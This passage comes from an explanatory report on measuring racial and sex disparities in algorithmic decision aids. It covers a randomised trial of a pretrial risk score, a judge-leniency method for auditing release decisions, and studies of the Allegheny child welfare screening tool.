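| Non-white women | 79.0% | 91.8% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences. In the raw figures for men and women together, the gap between white and non-white people was 3.9 percentage points without the PSA and 1.3 with it. But in samples this size, chance alone could easily change the gap by several points in either direction. A very large racial effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a moderate one.

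The results for women are also uncertain, because only 154 of the people in the study were non-white women. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. By their measure of principal fairness, the PSA increased an existing difference between the sexes.

Random assignment was not enough to produce those estimates, so the researchers also had to assume that the recorded facts captured everything relevant to both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. But judges also read a police officer's account of each incident, which was not in the data, so the researchers tested how far their results depended on the assumption. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) later used data from the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and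 the PSA alone. Its method needs only the assumptions that the experimental design guarantees, even though the PSA never decided a case by itself.

### Outcomes that courts see only after release

Most courts have not run an experiment, and their records show pretrial misconduct only for defendants they released. An auditor therefore cannot directly compare how a court or an algorithm treats Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull developed a method to address this problem in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021).

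Their method takes advantage of courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, for one racial group, the records show the following:

| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 60% (strict judge) | 10% |
| 80% (typical judge) | 14% |
| 100% (nobody, so extrapolated) | 18% |

Of every 1,000 defendants from this group, typical judges release 800, of whom 112 commit misconduct. The extrapolation suggests that 180 would do so if the judges released everyone. The judges therefore release 62% of the people who would commit misconduct (112 of 180) and 84% of the others (688 of 820). An auditor can repeat the calculation for another racial group and compare the rates.

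To test an algorithm, the auditor also has to estimate how the people it would release would behave. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the method to New York City and found that an algorithm that did not use race would still recommend release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

The result depends on the extrapolation. If the defendants whom even lenient judges detain are much riskier than the trend suggests, 18% is too low. The method also can't correct errors in recorded misconduct, so the uneven link between crime and arrest remains a problem.

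### Child welfare and staff discretion

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide which families to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives these staff a risk score. A 2021 survey found that 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

The Allegheny tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, as a proxy for serious harm. If staff removed Black children more readily in the past, the label contains that bias. The inputs have a similar problem because they include records of families' previous contact with public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) raises the concern that this could disadvantage families who once sought government help. A family that paid for private counselling might leave no such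 record.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that two researchers analysed the tool's ethics before the county used it and that an independent evaluation followed.

Staff may have offset some of the tool's bias. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, found that decisions by the tool alone would have been more racially unequal than those staff made with it. The researchers reached the same main conclusion when they repeated the analysis with updated data from the county. But the comparison is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone.

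A smaller gap also does not prove that staff corrected mistakes. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 60% of Black families and 40% of white families, and staff follow it in 70% of cases and decide the rest by coin flip. They would investigate 57% of Black families and 43% of white families. The gap would fall from 20 points to 14 even though staff had not used any judgement about the families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* is consistent with either staff correcting mistakes or staff departing from the tool at random. It found no racial difference in staff's willingness to follow recommendations that would have made existing inequalities worse.

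Random decisions would narrow racial disparities but would not be expected to protect children, so researchers need to know what happened to the children to tell whether a smaller disparity reflects insight or noise. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomised, for each family, whether child protection staff could see an algorithmic tool. When staff could see it, fewer children came to harm and racial disparities in decisions to investigate were smaller.

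The tool also shifted staff discussions towards topics that complemented its inputs, which suggests that staff used it for what the records contained and their own judgement for what was missing. The estimates of racial disparity are somewhat less certain, because some count families of unknown race as white. The experiment also left the tool's inputs and label unchanged, so it does not show whether a less biased label would narrow the disparities further or make little difference once staff use their own judgement.
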